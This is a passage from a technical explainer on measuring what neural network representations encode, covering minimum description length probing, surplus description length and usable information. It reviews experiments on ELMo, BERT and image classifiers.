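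This split was a heuristic until Yang, Shi and colleagues' *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gave it a proof. They show that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, as probes at the ceiling often do, the difference is, on average, an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. The proof assumes that the difference is never negative, which should hold if the final network fits the labels at least as well as the earlier ones predicted them.

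Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract *n* times the final model's loss on test data instead. The two results differ greatly when the labels are random. A probe that memorises random labels has almost no training loss, so Yang and colleagues' difference is nearly the whole codelength. Its test loss is no better than guessing, so Donoway and colleagues' difference is close to zero. Yang and colleagues' difference therefore includes everything the probe has stored, even if it doesn't help on new examples, while Donoway and colleagues' includes only what does help. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss gives a related measure, surplus description length.

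### The area under the learning curve

A learning curve plots a probe's loss on unseen data against the number of training examples. If Alice retrained the probe after every label, the online codelength would be the sum of the losses along this curve, which is the area under it. Retraining in blocks replaces the curve with a staircase, because the loss at the start of a block applies to the whole block. Because loss usually falls with more data, the staircase normally overestimates the area.

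The area under the curve can differ between two layers even when their curves end at nearly the same point. Suppose that layers A and B from the earlier example each have 4,096 dimensions, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension. A simple probe estimates the two class means from training examples, half from each class, and classifies new points by their position along the line between the estimated means. With 100 training examples, noise in the estimates tilts this line, and accuracy is about 90% on layer A and 98% on layer B. With 4,000 examples, accuracy is 99.8% on A and 99.99% on B. The class means are farther apart in layer B, which makes the right direction easier to find, so layer B should have the shorter codelength even though accuracy eventually saturates on both layers.

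Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, observed this kind of difference in image classifiers. They superimposed three handwritten digits as the red, green and blue channels of an image and used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 images, networks that saw only the red channel were no more accurate than networks that saw all three. But the red-only networks had a codelength about 430 bits shorter, because the three-channel networks predicted worse during roughly the first 2,000 images.

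These 430 bits are a small part of the 332,000 that the uniform code would need. Each label counts equally in the sum, so a difference early in training becomes a smaller share of the codelength as the dataset grows. This is hard to see on a learning curve with a logarithmic horizontal axis. In Voita and Titov's schedule, the last step, from 50% to 100% of the data, looks as wide as the step from 0.1% to 0.2%, but it contains 500 times as many labels.

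### Bayesian evidence as a third code

A third code uses neither a single set of weights nor a sequence of them. It averages the probability of the labels over all the weights that the prior allows:

*p*(labels) = ∫ Πᵢ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ, *θ*) *α*(*θ*) d*θ*.

Statisticians call this quantity the model evidence, and −log₂ of it is a codelength. The model evidence balances fit against complexity without a separate penalty. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign 1,000 binary labels, and their probabilities sum to one. A very flexible probe spreads its probability over many of them, so it assigns less to the labels that occurred. A probe that is too simple to fit those labels also assigns them a low probability.

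The evidence is also the ideal version of the online code. By the chain rule of probability, it equals the product of the probabilities predicted for each label given all the earlier ones. Each prediction averages over the weights according to how well they fit the labels so far. The order of the labels affects the individual predictions but not their product.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use the evidence to score representations. Since they cannot compute the integral exactly, they use the Laplace approximation. They find the best-fitting weights *θ*\* and treat the integrand around them as a Gaussian, which gives

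ln *p*(labels) ≈ ln *p*(labels | *θ*\*) + ln *α*(*θ*\*) + (*m*/2) ln 2π − ½ ln det *H*.

The matrix *H* describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from *θ*\*. A sharp peak means the weights need precise values, which lowers the evidence. A narrow *β* adds length to the variational code for the same reason.

Immer and colleagues choose a separate probe for each representation. They compare linear probes with probes that have one or two hidden layers, tune the weight decay of each, and keep the probe with the highest evidence. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, which is narrower when the decay is stronger. For most of the trained representations of words and word pairs, the best probe had a hidden layer. Linear probes could still overfit. On German part-of-speech tagging with BERT, weak weight decay widened the gap between training and test loss and lowered the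 evidence.

Over 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than trained ones. Immer and colleagues conclude that the evidence solves the problem of random representations matching trained ones. However, their random representations were either fresh noise for each token or a fixed random vector for each word type. They did not test untrained networks, which also carry information about neighbouring words and scored so well in Zhang and Bowman's experiments.

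More surprisingly, they found that fastText's fixed word vectors had higher evidence than BERT on every word-level task in Turkish. They attribute this to fastText building its vectors from parts of words, which suits a language that forms words from strings of suffixes.

### Why the variational code was loose on images

Blier and Ollivier trained networks to classify images and compared how well the variational and online codes compressed the labels. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the uniform code took 199 kilobits, the variational code more than 22 and the online code 4.1. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the uniform code took 166 kilobits, the variational code 89.0 and the online code 45.3. It is surprising that the variational code was longer than the online code, because variational training minimises the variational codelength, whereas the online code used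 networks trained in the ordinary way.

Under strong assumptions, classical theory shows that the two-part, Bayesian and online codes all approach the same length for large *n*, so it gave no reason to expect such a gap. That length is the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels plus (*m*/2) log₂ *n* bits for *m* parameters. Deep networks and many probes violate these assumptions. For a linear probe with 4,097 parameters and 1,000 labels, the second term alone would be about 20,400 bits.

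The variational codelength equals the Bayesian codelength plus the divergence between *β* and the true posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the weights once the labels are known. It is therefore too long when *β* matches the posterior poorly. Blier and Ollivier suggest that this may happen because training doesn't find the best *β*, or because independent Gaussians can't approximate the posterior, in which weights can depend on one another. Another possibility is that the exact Bayesian code is longer than the online code. They tried several priors with similar results and so doubt that the prior was the cause, but they leave the question open.

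Voita and Titov found no such gap when they probed ELMo. The variational and online codes gave similar lengths and mostly the same ranking of layers, and they suspect that the gap came from Blier and Ollivier's particular variational method. A long variational code may reflect a poor approximation rather than a poor representation, so it is useful to compute the online code as well.

### Choices that change the codelength

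A codelength depends on everything Alice and Bob agree on in advance, starting with the type of probe. Researchers can use the same probe for every layer or, like Immer and colleagues, choose the best one for each. Strictly, Alice should then tell Bob which one she chose. Pagani and colleagues searched 100 combinations of settings for the shortest code, and naming one of 100 takes 6.6 bits. This is negligible for a large dataset but more than the 5.4-bit difference between layers A and B when Bob already knows the best probe.

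The prior matters most in the variational code. With a fixed prior, the codelength, like the nuclear norm, depends on the scale of the activations. Rescaling them changes the divergence from the prior but not how well the classes separate. A prior whose width adapts to each representation avoids this problem, because rescaling the width along with the weights leaves the evidence unchanged. In the online code, scale can affect the codelength through the learning rate and weight decay. Standardising the activations of every layer in the same way removes differences in overall scale.

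The block schedule has to suit the size of the dataset. Voita and Titov's main experiment had 950,028 training labels, so even the first block contained 950. On 1,000 labels, the same percentages would produce probes trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, and the codelength would depend heavily on which examples came first. Donoway and colleagues advise using the same order in every comparison or averaging over several orders. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, average over ten orders. They train the probe on 10% of the data before coding starts, then update it after every ten examples.

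The optimiser and regularisation matter because a confident mistake adds many bits to the description length. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of one in a million, encoding that label takes 20 bits, the same as encoding 250 labels in the last block of layer C. Such mistakes are likely near the ceiling because a linear probe that separates its training examples perfectly can always reduce its log-loss further by enlarging its weights. Its confidence therefore depends on the weight decay and on when training stops.

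The risk is greatest in the early blocks, where the training sets are small. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network started to beat the uniform code on new labels after about 1,000 examples, but its total codelength didn't drop below the uniform code's until 5,000. When they let Alice choose the best stopping point for each block and send it to Bob, the codelength fell from 45.3 to 34.9 kilobits with the same architecture and data.

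To reduce overconfidence when they retrain from scratch at each block, Bornschein and colleagues set aside 10% of the labels sent so far and use them to fit a single number that rescales the network's scores before the softmax. They also tested networks that learn continuously, replaying old examples as new ones arrive. For the same amount of computation, these networks usually gave shorter codes than retraining from scratch. Because the training procedure affects code length, a comparison of layers needs to use the same procedure, tuned with the same effort, for each layer.

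## What description length has shown, and how it depends on the amount of data

Voita and Titov proposed codelength for cases where probes reach similar accuracy on very different tasks or networks. They tested it on ELMo by comparing real part-of-speech tags with the random tags of a control task, and the trained network with a copy that had random weights. Researchers know in advance which side of each comparison should do better, so the comparisons also test the measure itself. Later studies have applied codelength to transformers, often without a known answer to check it against.

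### Real and random tags on ELMo

The main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and predicted one of 45 tags for each word from each of ELMo's three layers. Layer 0, the input layer, gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and layers 1 and 2 add context. The table shows accuracy in per cent and codelength in kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Variational code: real | Variational code: random | Online code: real | Online code: random |
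|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, which layer 0 identifies, whereas a real tag can also depend on the rest of the sentence. Yet the random tags took 64% more bits to encode with the variational code and 75% more with the online code. Voita and Titov conclude that accuracy is wrong here and codelength is right. This undervalues accuracy a little, since the random tags are easier to predict once the probe has learned them.

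The random tags take more bits to encode because the probe has to learn a separate tag for every word type. After pruning, the variational probe for the random tags was also larger, with 214 units in the first hidden layer and 137 in the second, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in every design except the two with 50 units. The code for the random tags was more than 50% longer in all ten designs.

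The comparison between layers 1 and 2 is closer to the problem of saturated accuracy. Their accuracies on the real tags differ by 0.2 points, while their codelengths differ by about 20%. The codelengths stayed well apart across five random seeds, but which layer had the higher accuracy depended on the seed. Layer 1 led by 97.48 to 97.31 with one seed, and layer 2 led by 97.48 to 97.38 with another. Across the ten probe designs, however, accuracy favoured layer 1 every time, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Codelength therefore gave the same order as accuracy generally did, and a single run was enough to show it. Nobody knows the true order of these two layers, as Voita and Titov point out, and selectivity on the same data puts layer 2 first.

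### Trained and random networks

For the second comparison, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the input layer with random matrices but kept the trained word vectors. They used seven "edge probing" tasks, in which the probe sees only the vectors for one or two spans of a sentence. In coreference, for example, it predicts whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The table gives the results for layer 1, with the trained network first in each pair. The last two columns give the random network's figure divided by the trained network's.

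| Task | Accuracy | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) | Ratio of error rates | Ratio of online codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 | 1.95 | 1.53 |
| Constituents | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 / 90.3 | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| Named entities | 95.0 / 93.5 | 27 / 34 | 27 / 35 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
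| Semantic roles | 91.9 / 84.4 | 228 / 306 | 212 / 365 | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| Coreference | 92.9 / 90.7 | 50.3 / 54.5 | 51 / 65 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Relations | 75.2 / 69.1 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 8.8 / 11.8 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

The trained network had the shorter code on every task, but accuracy also separated the two networks. On parts of speech, the probe on the random network made almost twice as many errors, although the accuracies were close (95.7% against 97.8%). With 212,121 test items, this difference is far larger than sampling error. The ratio between the two networks' error rates is larger than the ratio between their online codelengths on four tasks and smaller on two. Much of codelength's apparent advantage here comes from comparing it with accuracy rather than error rate. However, error rates are only useful when there are enough errors to compare, and a probe at its ceiling on a few hundred test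 items makes hardly any.

The gap between the trained and random networks was smallest on coreference with the variational code. On layer 2 it reversed, with code lengths of 56.8 kilobits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one. On the same layer, the ordinary probe was more accurate on the trained network (92.2% against 90.4%), and the online code was shorter for it (55 kilobits against 65). The variational probe probably fitted the trained layer badly, because its accuracy was slightly lower there than on the random layer (90.3% against 90.5%).

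The two codes also give different orders for trained layers 1 and 2 on two tasks. For named entities, the variational code takes 27 kilobits on layer 1 and 30 on layer 2, but the online code takes 27 and 26. The same happens on relations, so a difference of 10% or less may depend on the choice of code. Later studies, such as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), mostly use the online code.

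### Removing test items that a probe can memorise

Some researchers doubt that codelength is needed to distinguish trained networks from random ones. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, probed BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and copies of both with random weights. In many of their 17 datasets, test items repeated words or phrases from the training data, so a probe could label them from memory. Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed these items and scored ordinary probes on the rest.

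On part-of-speech tags from the Penn Treebank, a probe with one hidden layer then scored 84.3% on BERT and 48.8% on its random copy. By their count, a probe could label 97% of the original test set by memorization, so this comparison uses only about 1,600 of 56,684 items. The method did not work in every case. A linear probe predicting whether two words were grammatically linked scored 63.9% on RoBERTa and 64.2% on its random copy.

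The gap on parts of speech is also large partly because the baseline is weaker. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report percentage drops which imply that, before they removed anything, the trained and random models had accuracies of 97.1% and 82.9%, a gap of 14 points. Voita and Titov found a gap of 2 points on ELMo, but their random network kept its trained word vectors, which a fully random BERT lacks.

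Ray Choudhury and Kalra add the theoretical objection that, in the classical approximation from the previous section, the term for the probe's parameters is the same for any two representations tested with the same probe, so only the log-loss could separate them. But the approximation fails here too. For a linear probe from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors to 48 tags, with the 2,070,382 training labels behind the part-of-speech row in the table above, that term alone would be 387 kilobits, while Voita and Titov sent all those labels in 192 kilobits with a larger probe.

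A harder test set can still bring back differences in accuracy, much as switching from tagging to parsing did for Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their conclusion to large datasets and say they do not mean it as a general criticism of codelength.

### Later studies, with and without an independent check

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) provide the clearest later case of codelength changing while accuracy stays flat, in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. They studied versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often learn the shortcut of answering yes if the first sentence contains every word of the second. Debiasing methods train a model to rely less on this shortcut. To test whether debiasing also removes information about the overlap from the representation, Mendelson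 and Belinkov trained linear probes to predict whether a sentence pair had this overlap.

On models trained with SNLI, a corpus of sentence pairs, the probe's accuracy was 93.8% for the ordinary model and 94.6% for one of the debiased models, a difference within sampling error for a test set of 732 pairs. Compression with the online code was 4.6 for the ordinary model and 5.8 for the debiased one, a difference of more than three standard errors over five training runs. However, that debiased model had the highest compression of the seven, and two of the others had lower compression than the ordinary model.

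On a second corpus, MultiNLI, accuracy was further from its ceiling and confirmed the direction of the effect. It was 88.8% for the ordinary model and between 90.9% and 93.6% for the eight debiased ones, while compression rose from 3.2 to between 3.6 and 4.9. Compression also increased when Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened one debiasing method in steps.

They also compared compression with each model's success on test sets designed to defeat the shortcuts. Six of the seven correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, and the seventh was −0.26. Each was calculated from only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level. The correlations therefore give little support to the codelength results, and the evidence from MultiNLI is stronger.

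In other studies accuracy was below its ceiling, so codelength added less. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, trained networks to discard information about a writer's or subject's gender, age or race. Codelength for these attributes rose, but new probes also fell to nearly random performance, which independently suggests that the information had become hard to extract. Heidenreich and Williams (2022), in *EigenNoise*, compared word vectors built without any training text with GloVe vectors, which come from a large corpus. The GloVe vectors had shorter codes as long as the vectors stayed fixed. Accuracy on parts of speech was also higher for GloVe, at 88.1% compared with 74.2%.

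In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used 396,347 biographies to measure how well each layer of several models compressed the subject's gender. Compression fell over successive layers, then rose to its maximum in the last one. Around the low point, copies of the models with random weights compressed gender better than the trained models did. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that models first suppress information about gender and then rebuild it. However, the comparison with random weights doesn't show that the trained models discarded the information, which may only have become harder for the probe to read.

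They also scored debiased models on benchmarks for bias in a model's output, with conflicting results. Further training BERT-large on text with the genders swapped made it slightly more biased on CrowS-Pairs (56.9, up from 55.3, where 50 is ideal) but far less biased on DiFair (84.6, up from 58.7, where 100 is ideal). Some methods reduced bias in the output while making gender more compressible inside the model. Output benchmarks test something different from compression, so they can't validate the pattern across layers, whether or not they agree with it. Whether compression predicts biased decisions is a separate question.

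Linguistic theory offers a partial check on description-length results in phonology. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) trained small transformers to inflect words in seven languages and probed them for features of speech sounds. Two of the languages, Turkish and Hungarian, have vowel harmony, a rule that the vowels in a word must agree in certain features. Compression for harmony was high in the encoder's output, which combines information from the whole word, but the features involved did not stand out in the vectors for single sounds. This pattern is expected for a rule that spans a word.

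Another result, which fits less well, is that on single sounds a network trained only to copy words did at least as well as the one trained to inflect them. Astrach and Pinter suspect noise in the data. They report compression but not accuracy, so we cannot tell from their results whether codelength revealed anything that accuracy would have missed. As a control they shuffled the labels, and compression stayed below 1, but the same would happen with almost any representation.

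Pagani and colleagues found that codelength can saturate along with accuracy. They gave pure sine waves to Chronos-Bolt, a time-series forecasting model, and trained probes to predict whether the frequency was above a threshold. In all four blocks of the decoder, the part of the model that generates the forecast, accuracy was nearly perfect and space saving was close to 1. Both were lower at the output layer, where mean accuracy was 95.7%. Codelength showed no visible difference between the four blocks, but when space saving is this close to 1, it would hide even a twofold difference in codelength.

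As an independent check, Pagani and colleagues erased the linear information about frequency from one layer at a time and measured the error in the frequency of the generated signal. Erasure in the last block raised the error from 137.7 to 139.9, while erasure in the first lowered it slightly, to 137.6. Blocks with nearly the same space saving therefore differed in how much the forecast depended on them. This check is weak because the intact model's error was already close to 145, the error expected of a model that has lost all information about frequency.

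### Rankings that change with the amount of data

All these codelengths depend on how many labels the researcher sends, and a different number could give a different ranking. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raise this point, the main technical objection to the measure, in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. Let *L*(*n*) be the expected loss on new examples after the probe has trained on *n* examples. The learning curve, which they call the loss-data curve, plots *L*(*n*) against *n*. Testing a fully trained probe measures the curve's height at one value of *n*, while the online codelength approximates the area under the curve. If the curves of two representations cross, either measure can change its ranking as *n* grows.

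Whitney and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They compared three representations of handwritten digits using 60 and 31,936 training images, and the three layers of ELMo using 461 and 474,838 part-of-speech labels. The table gives loss and codelength in nats, or natural-log units (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Representation | Loss, small dataset | Codelength, small dataset | Loss, large dataset | Codelength, large dataset |
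|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 123 | 0.05 | 2,165 |
| Digits: raw pixels | 1.54 | 147 | 0.10 | 5,002 |
| Digits: autoencoder | 0.70 | 94 | 0.13 | 4,898 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,648 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 |

The autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into eight numbers, had both the lowest loss and the shortest code with 60 images. With 31,936 images it had the highest loss, but its code was still slightly shorter than that of the raw pixels, because the code's total length includes the early images, on which the autoencoder did better. In ELMo, layer 0 had the shortest code with 461 labels and by far the longest with 474,838.

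In both experiments, the representation that lost its lead was one from which a probe learns quickly but never very well. Once two layers' curves have levelled off at the same loss, each new label adds the same number of bits to both codes, so their order can no longer change. Layers 1 and 2 of ELMo, which have almost the same accuracy, kept the same order at both dataset sizes. The objection is most serious when the dataset is too small for the curves to have levelled off, or when one layer has a clearly worse final loss. But even a small difference in final loss adds up over enough labels. For layers A and B from the first section, the best possible probes differ by about 5.4 bits per 1,000 labels, or 5,400 bits per million.

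### A case in which two curves cross

Whitney and colleagues give an artificial example that makes the crossing easy to calculate. Suppose each input is a string of 200 random binary digits, labelled by whether the sum of a hidden subset of those digits is odd or even. The first representation is a noisy copy of the label, which we will assume is wrong 5% of the time. A probe given this error rate can use the copy without any training, but it will always need 0.286 bits per label.

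The second representation is the string of digits itself. Each training example gives the probe one linear equation about which digits belong to the subset. Until the probe has enough equations, its predictions are no better than chance, and each label takes 1 bit to encode. With 200 independent equations, it can solve for the subset and predict every later label with certainty, so the codelength stops growing at 200 bits.

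| Number of labels | Noisy copy: codelength | Digits: codelength | Noisy copy: accuracy on the next label | Digits: accuracy on the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 100 | 95% | 50% |
| 500 | 143 | 200 | 95% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 286 | 200 | 95% | 100% |

Accuracy becomes higher with the digits than with the noisy copy soon after 200 labels, when the probe can solve the equations. Codelength becomes shorter with the digits only at 698 labels, because by then the noisy copy has also needed 200 bits. The measures disagree between those two points because accuracy reflects how well the probe predicts the next label, while codelength also includes the bits needed to encode every earlier label.

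### Surplus description length and sample complexity

To remove the dependence on *n*, Whitney and colleagues first fix a target loss *ε*, which they call the tolerance, and then measure what it costs to reach it. They define two measures. Surplus description length is the loss above the tolerance, summed over all training sizes:

SDL(*ε*) = Σₙ max(0, *L*(*n*) − *ε*), for *n* = 1, 2, 3, …

On the plot, this is the area between the loss-data curve and a horizontal line at height *ε*. The *ε* sample complexity is the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ *ε*, which is where the curve first reaches that line. If more data never makes the probe worse, labels beyond this point change neither measure. If the labels run out before the curve reaches the line, the researcher can report only a lower bound, which shows that the dataset was too small.

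Layers C and D from the previous section show why this is useful at the ceiling. With 1,000 labels, their codelengths were 208 and 340 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits per label, layer C has a surplus of 90 bits from the first block of labels, 20 from the second and 10 from the third, or 120 in all. Layer D has 90, 70 and 80, or 240 in all. Now suppose that another 99,000 labels arrive and that each takes 0.08 bits with either layer. Compression rises from 4.8 to 12.3 for C and from 2.9 to 12.1 for D, so the layers look almost identical. The surpluses stay at 120 and 240 bits because each new label takes fewer bits than the tolerance.

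ELMo shows the same effect. On the larger dataset, layer 2's codelength was 1.24 times layer 1's. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, layer 2's surplus description length was 2.6 times layer 1's (7,070 nats against 2,765). The sample complexity was 237,967 labels for layer 1 and 474,838 for layer 2, although these are only the first sizes tried at which the loss fell below the tolerance. Layer 0's loss did not fall below the tolerance at any size tried.

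### What choosing the tolerance costs

The ranking no longer depends on the size of the dataset, but it can depend on the tolerance. In the example with the hidden subset, the noisy copy ranks higher at a tolerance of 0.3 bits. Its loss is below 0.3 bits from the start, so its surplus is zero, while the digits have a surplus of about 140 bits. At a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the digits rank higher. Their surplus is about 180 bits, while the noisy copy's is infinite because its loss never falls to 0.1 bits.

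Near the ceiling, a high tolerance discards much of the difference between layers. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, the surpluses of C and D fall to 50 and 80, so the gap between them shrinks from 120 bits to 30. A tolerance can also be too low for any probe to reach. If a random 1% of two-class labels are wrong, no probe can get its expected loss below 0.08 bits, and any lower tolerance gives every layer an infinite surplus. In the ELMo experiment, the tolerance of 0.1 nats was just above the final losses of 0.08 and 0.09. A tolerance of 0.07 would have given only lower bounds on both layers' surpluses.

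For research benchmarks, Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the raw inputs with all the labels and using its validation loss as the tolerance. This guarantees that the tolerance is attainable, but it requires training another model, and surpluses are comparable only between studies that use the same tolerance. For practical applications, they suggest basing the tolerance on the system's requirements. Sample complexity can also be measured with an accuracy target, for example as the number of labels a probe needs to reach 95%. A target much closer to 100% would require a very large test set, as explained in the first section.

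Estimating the curve takes little computing time. Whitney and colleagues trained probes at 10 to 20 dataset sizes, with four to eight runs at each, and the ELMo experiment took about an hour on one graphics processor. Labeling the data takes more effort, because the dataset has to be large enough for every layer to reach the tolerance.

Donoway and colleagues' excess description length uses each probe's final test loss in place of a chosen tolerance. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) instead uses the final predictor's loss on the encoded data, as Blier and Ollivier did. If the test losses for layers C and D match the losses in their last blocks, the excess description lengths are 208 − 80 = 128 bits for C and 340 − 100 = 240 bits for D.

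The drawback is that each layer now has its own baseline. A layer scores close to zero if the probe learns the property almost at once, but also if the layer holds no information about the property, because the probe's loss never improves. The score can therefore rank layers only if the probes' final losses are nearly equal, as they often are at the ceiling, and researchers should report those losses with it.

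Like codelength, these measures depend on the training algorithm. For example, Donoway and colleagues note that a high learning rate may lower the final loss but worsen the early predictions. All these measures come from the same loss-data curve, so publishing the curve for each layer lets readers check whether the ranking holds at other dataset sizes and tolerances.

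## Usable information

The codelengths and surpluses in the last two sections include the extra bits needed to learn the probe. Usable information excludes those bits and measures only how well the best probe of a stated type can predict the labels. It avoids a problem with the simpler approach of measuring how much information about the label a layer contains.

### Why mutual information does not rank layers

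Pimentel and colleagues argue that probing should estimate the mutual information between a label *Y* and a representation *R*:

*I*(*Y*; *R*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*).

The entropy *H*(*Y*) is the average number of bits needed to encode a label without the representation, and *H*(*Y* | *R*) is the average number needed with it. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit. Nobody can compute *H*(*Y* | *R*) exactly, because that requires knowing the true probability of each label given each vector. But a probe's expected log-loss is never below *H*(*Y* | *R*), so subtracting that loss from *H*(*Y*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex it is.

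They then prove that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about the label as the original sentence does, assuming that BERT gives every word in every context a different vector. The vectors are a function of the sentence, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain more information than it does. Under the assumption, the sentence is also a function of the vectors, so they cannot contain less. The assumption is mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences, though it does not account for the rounding of numbers in a computer.

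The same argument applies to any layer that gives different inputs different vectors, including the layers of an untrained network. All such layers have the same mutual information with the label, so mutual information cannot rank them. (A single word's vector in the input layer is an exception, because it does not identify the rest of the sentence.) The layers are still not equally useful, because the function that recovers the sentence might amount to a lookup table with an entry for every possible sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a precise definition of how easily a probe can extract the information.

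### Control functions and probe error

Mutual information can still measure how much the context of a word adds to the word itself. Pimentel and colleagues measured this with control functions, which replace each BERT vector with a fixed vector for the same word, such as its fastText vector. The gain is the original vector's mutual information with the label minus the replacement's. To estimate it, they trained 50 probes on each kind of vector, kept the best probe for each, and compared the log-losses.

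For English parts of speech, the label entropy was 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT left 0.23 bits unexplained and the probe on fastText left 0.39, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because the fastText vector is a function of the BERT vector, so the probe on BERT must have been further from the best possible predictor than the probe on fastText. Labeling the grammatical relation between two words depends more on context, and on that task the gain was positive in all eleven languages and largest in English, at 0.55 bits.

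With perfect probes, the gain would be the same for every model whose vectors identify the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the gain would then describe the language rather than the representation.

Zhu and Rudzicz replied in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* by splitting the expected log-loss of a probe into three terms:

log-loss = *H*(*Y*) − *I*(*Y*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

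Here *p* is the true probability of the labels given the representation, and *q* is the probe's estimate. The last term, the probe error, is zero only if *p* and *q* agree. A low log-loss can therefore mean that the representation is informative or that the probe has learned the task well. Pimentel and colleagues had called this distinction a false dichotomy.

Together, this formula and the result about BERT imply that two layers can differ in log-loss only through probe error, if each layer identifies the input. The label entropy is the same for every layer, and under this condition so is the mutual information. Probe error, which both papers treat as something to minimise, is then the only term that can be used to rank the layers.

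The formula is also the basis of Zhu and Rudzicz's finding that control functions and control tasks have similar errors. Each method trains a second probe, using altered vectors for control functions and random labels for control tasks, then subtracts the log-loss on the real task from the second probe's log-loss. Apart from constants, the result is the mutual information plus the difference between the two probes' errors. The errors cancel if the probes fit equally well.

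The experiments supported this less well than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They trained probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings on multilingual BERT and ranked them by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by gain, measured in log-loss. The rank correlation between the two was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. These values are close to zero, so the choice of criterion largely determined which probes ranked highest. Zhu and Rudzicz describe the agreement as high because switching between accuracy and log-loss within either method gave similar correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18, but those are also close to zero. They did not compare selectivity and gain with both measured in log-loss, which is the case that the derivation covers.

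### Information that a family of probes can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines usable information relative to a predictive family *V*, the set of predictors that someone is allowed to use. Each member *f* takes either a representation or an empty input, written ∅, and returns a probability for every label. For any prediction that a member can make, *V* must also contain a member that makes that prediction for every input, so that the user can ignore the representation. Linear probes meet this condition because setting the weights to zero leaves only the bias.

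The V-entropy is the lowest expected log-loss that the family can achieve without the representation, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest it can achieve with it:

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) = min E[−log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*)],

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*) = min E[−log₂ *f*[*R*](*Y*)],

where each minimum is over all *f* in *V*. (Strictly, it is an infimum, since no single member may attain it.) V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

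*I*ᵥ(*R* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *R*).

If *V* contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family that can still match the label frequencies, it is the mutual information minus the smallest probe error the family can reach. If *V* contains linear functions that predict a number with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, it is the share of variance explained, *R*², times the total variance.

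Usable information can increase from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with an encrypted message. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text. But a program that processes ordinary language can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message.

Suppose the label is a random bit, and a sender encrypts it by flipping it whenever a second random bit, the key, is 1. One layer holds the encrypted bit and the key as two coordinates. Together they determine the label, so the mutual information between the layer and the label is 1 bit. But neither coordinate is correlated with the label, so the best linear probe gives both labels a probability of 0.5, and the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer computes the decrypted bit and stores it in one coordinate,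 the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit. A probe with a hidden layer can decrypt the bit itself, so both layers have 1 bit of usable information for a family of such probes.

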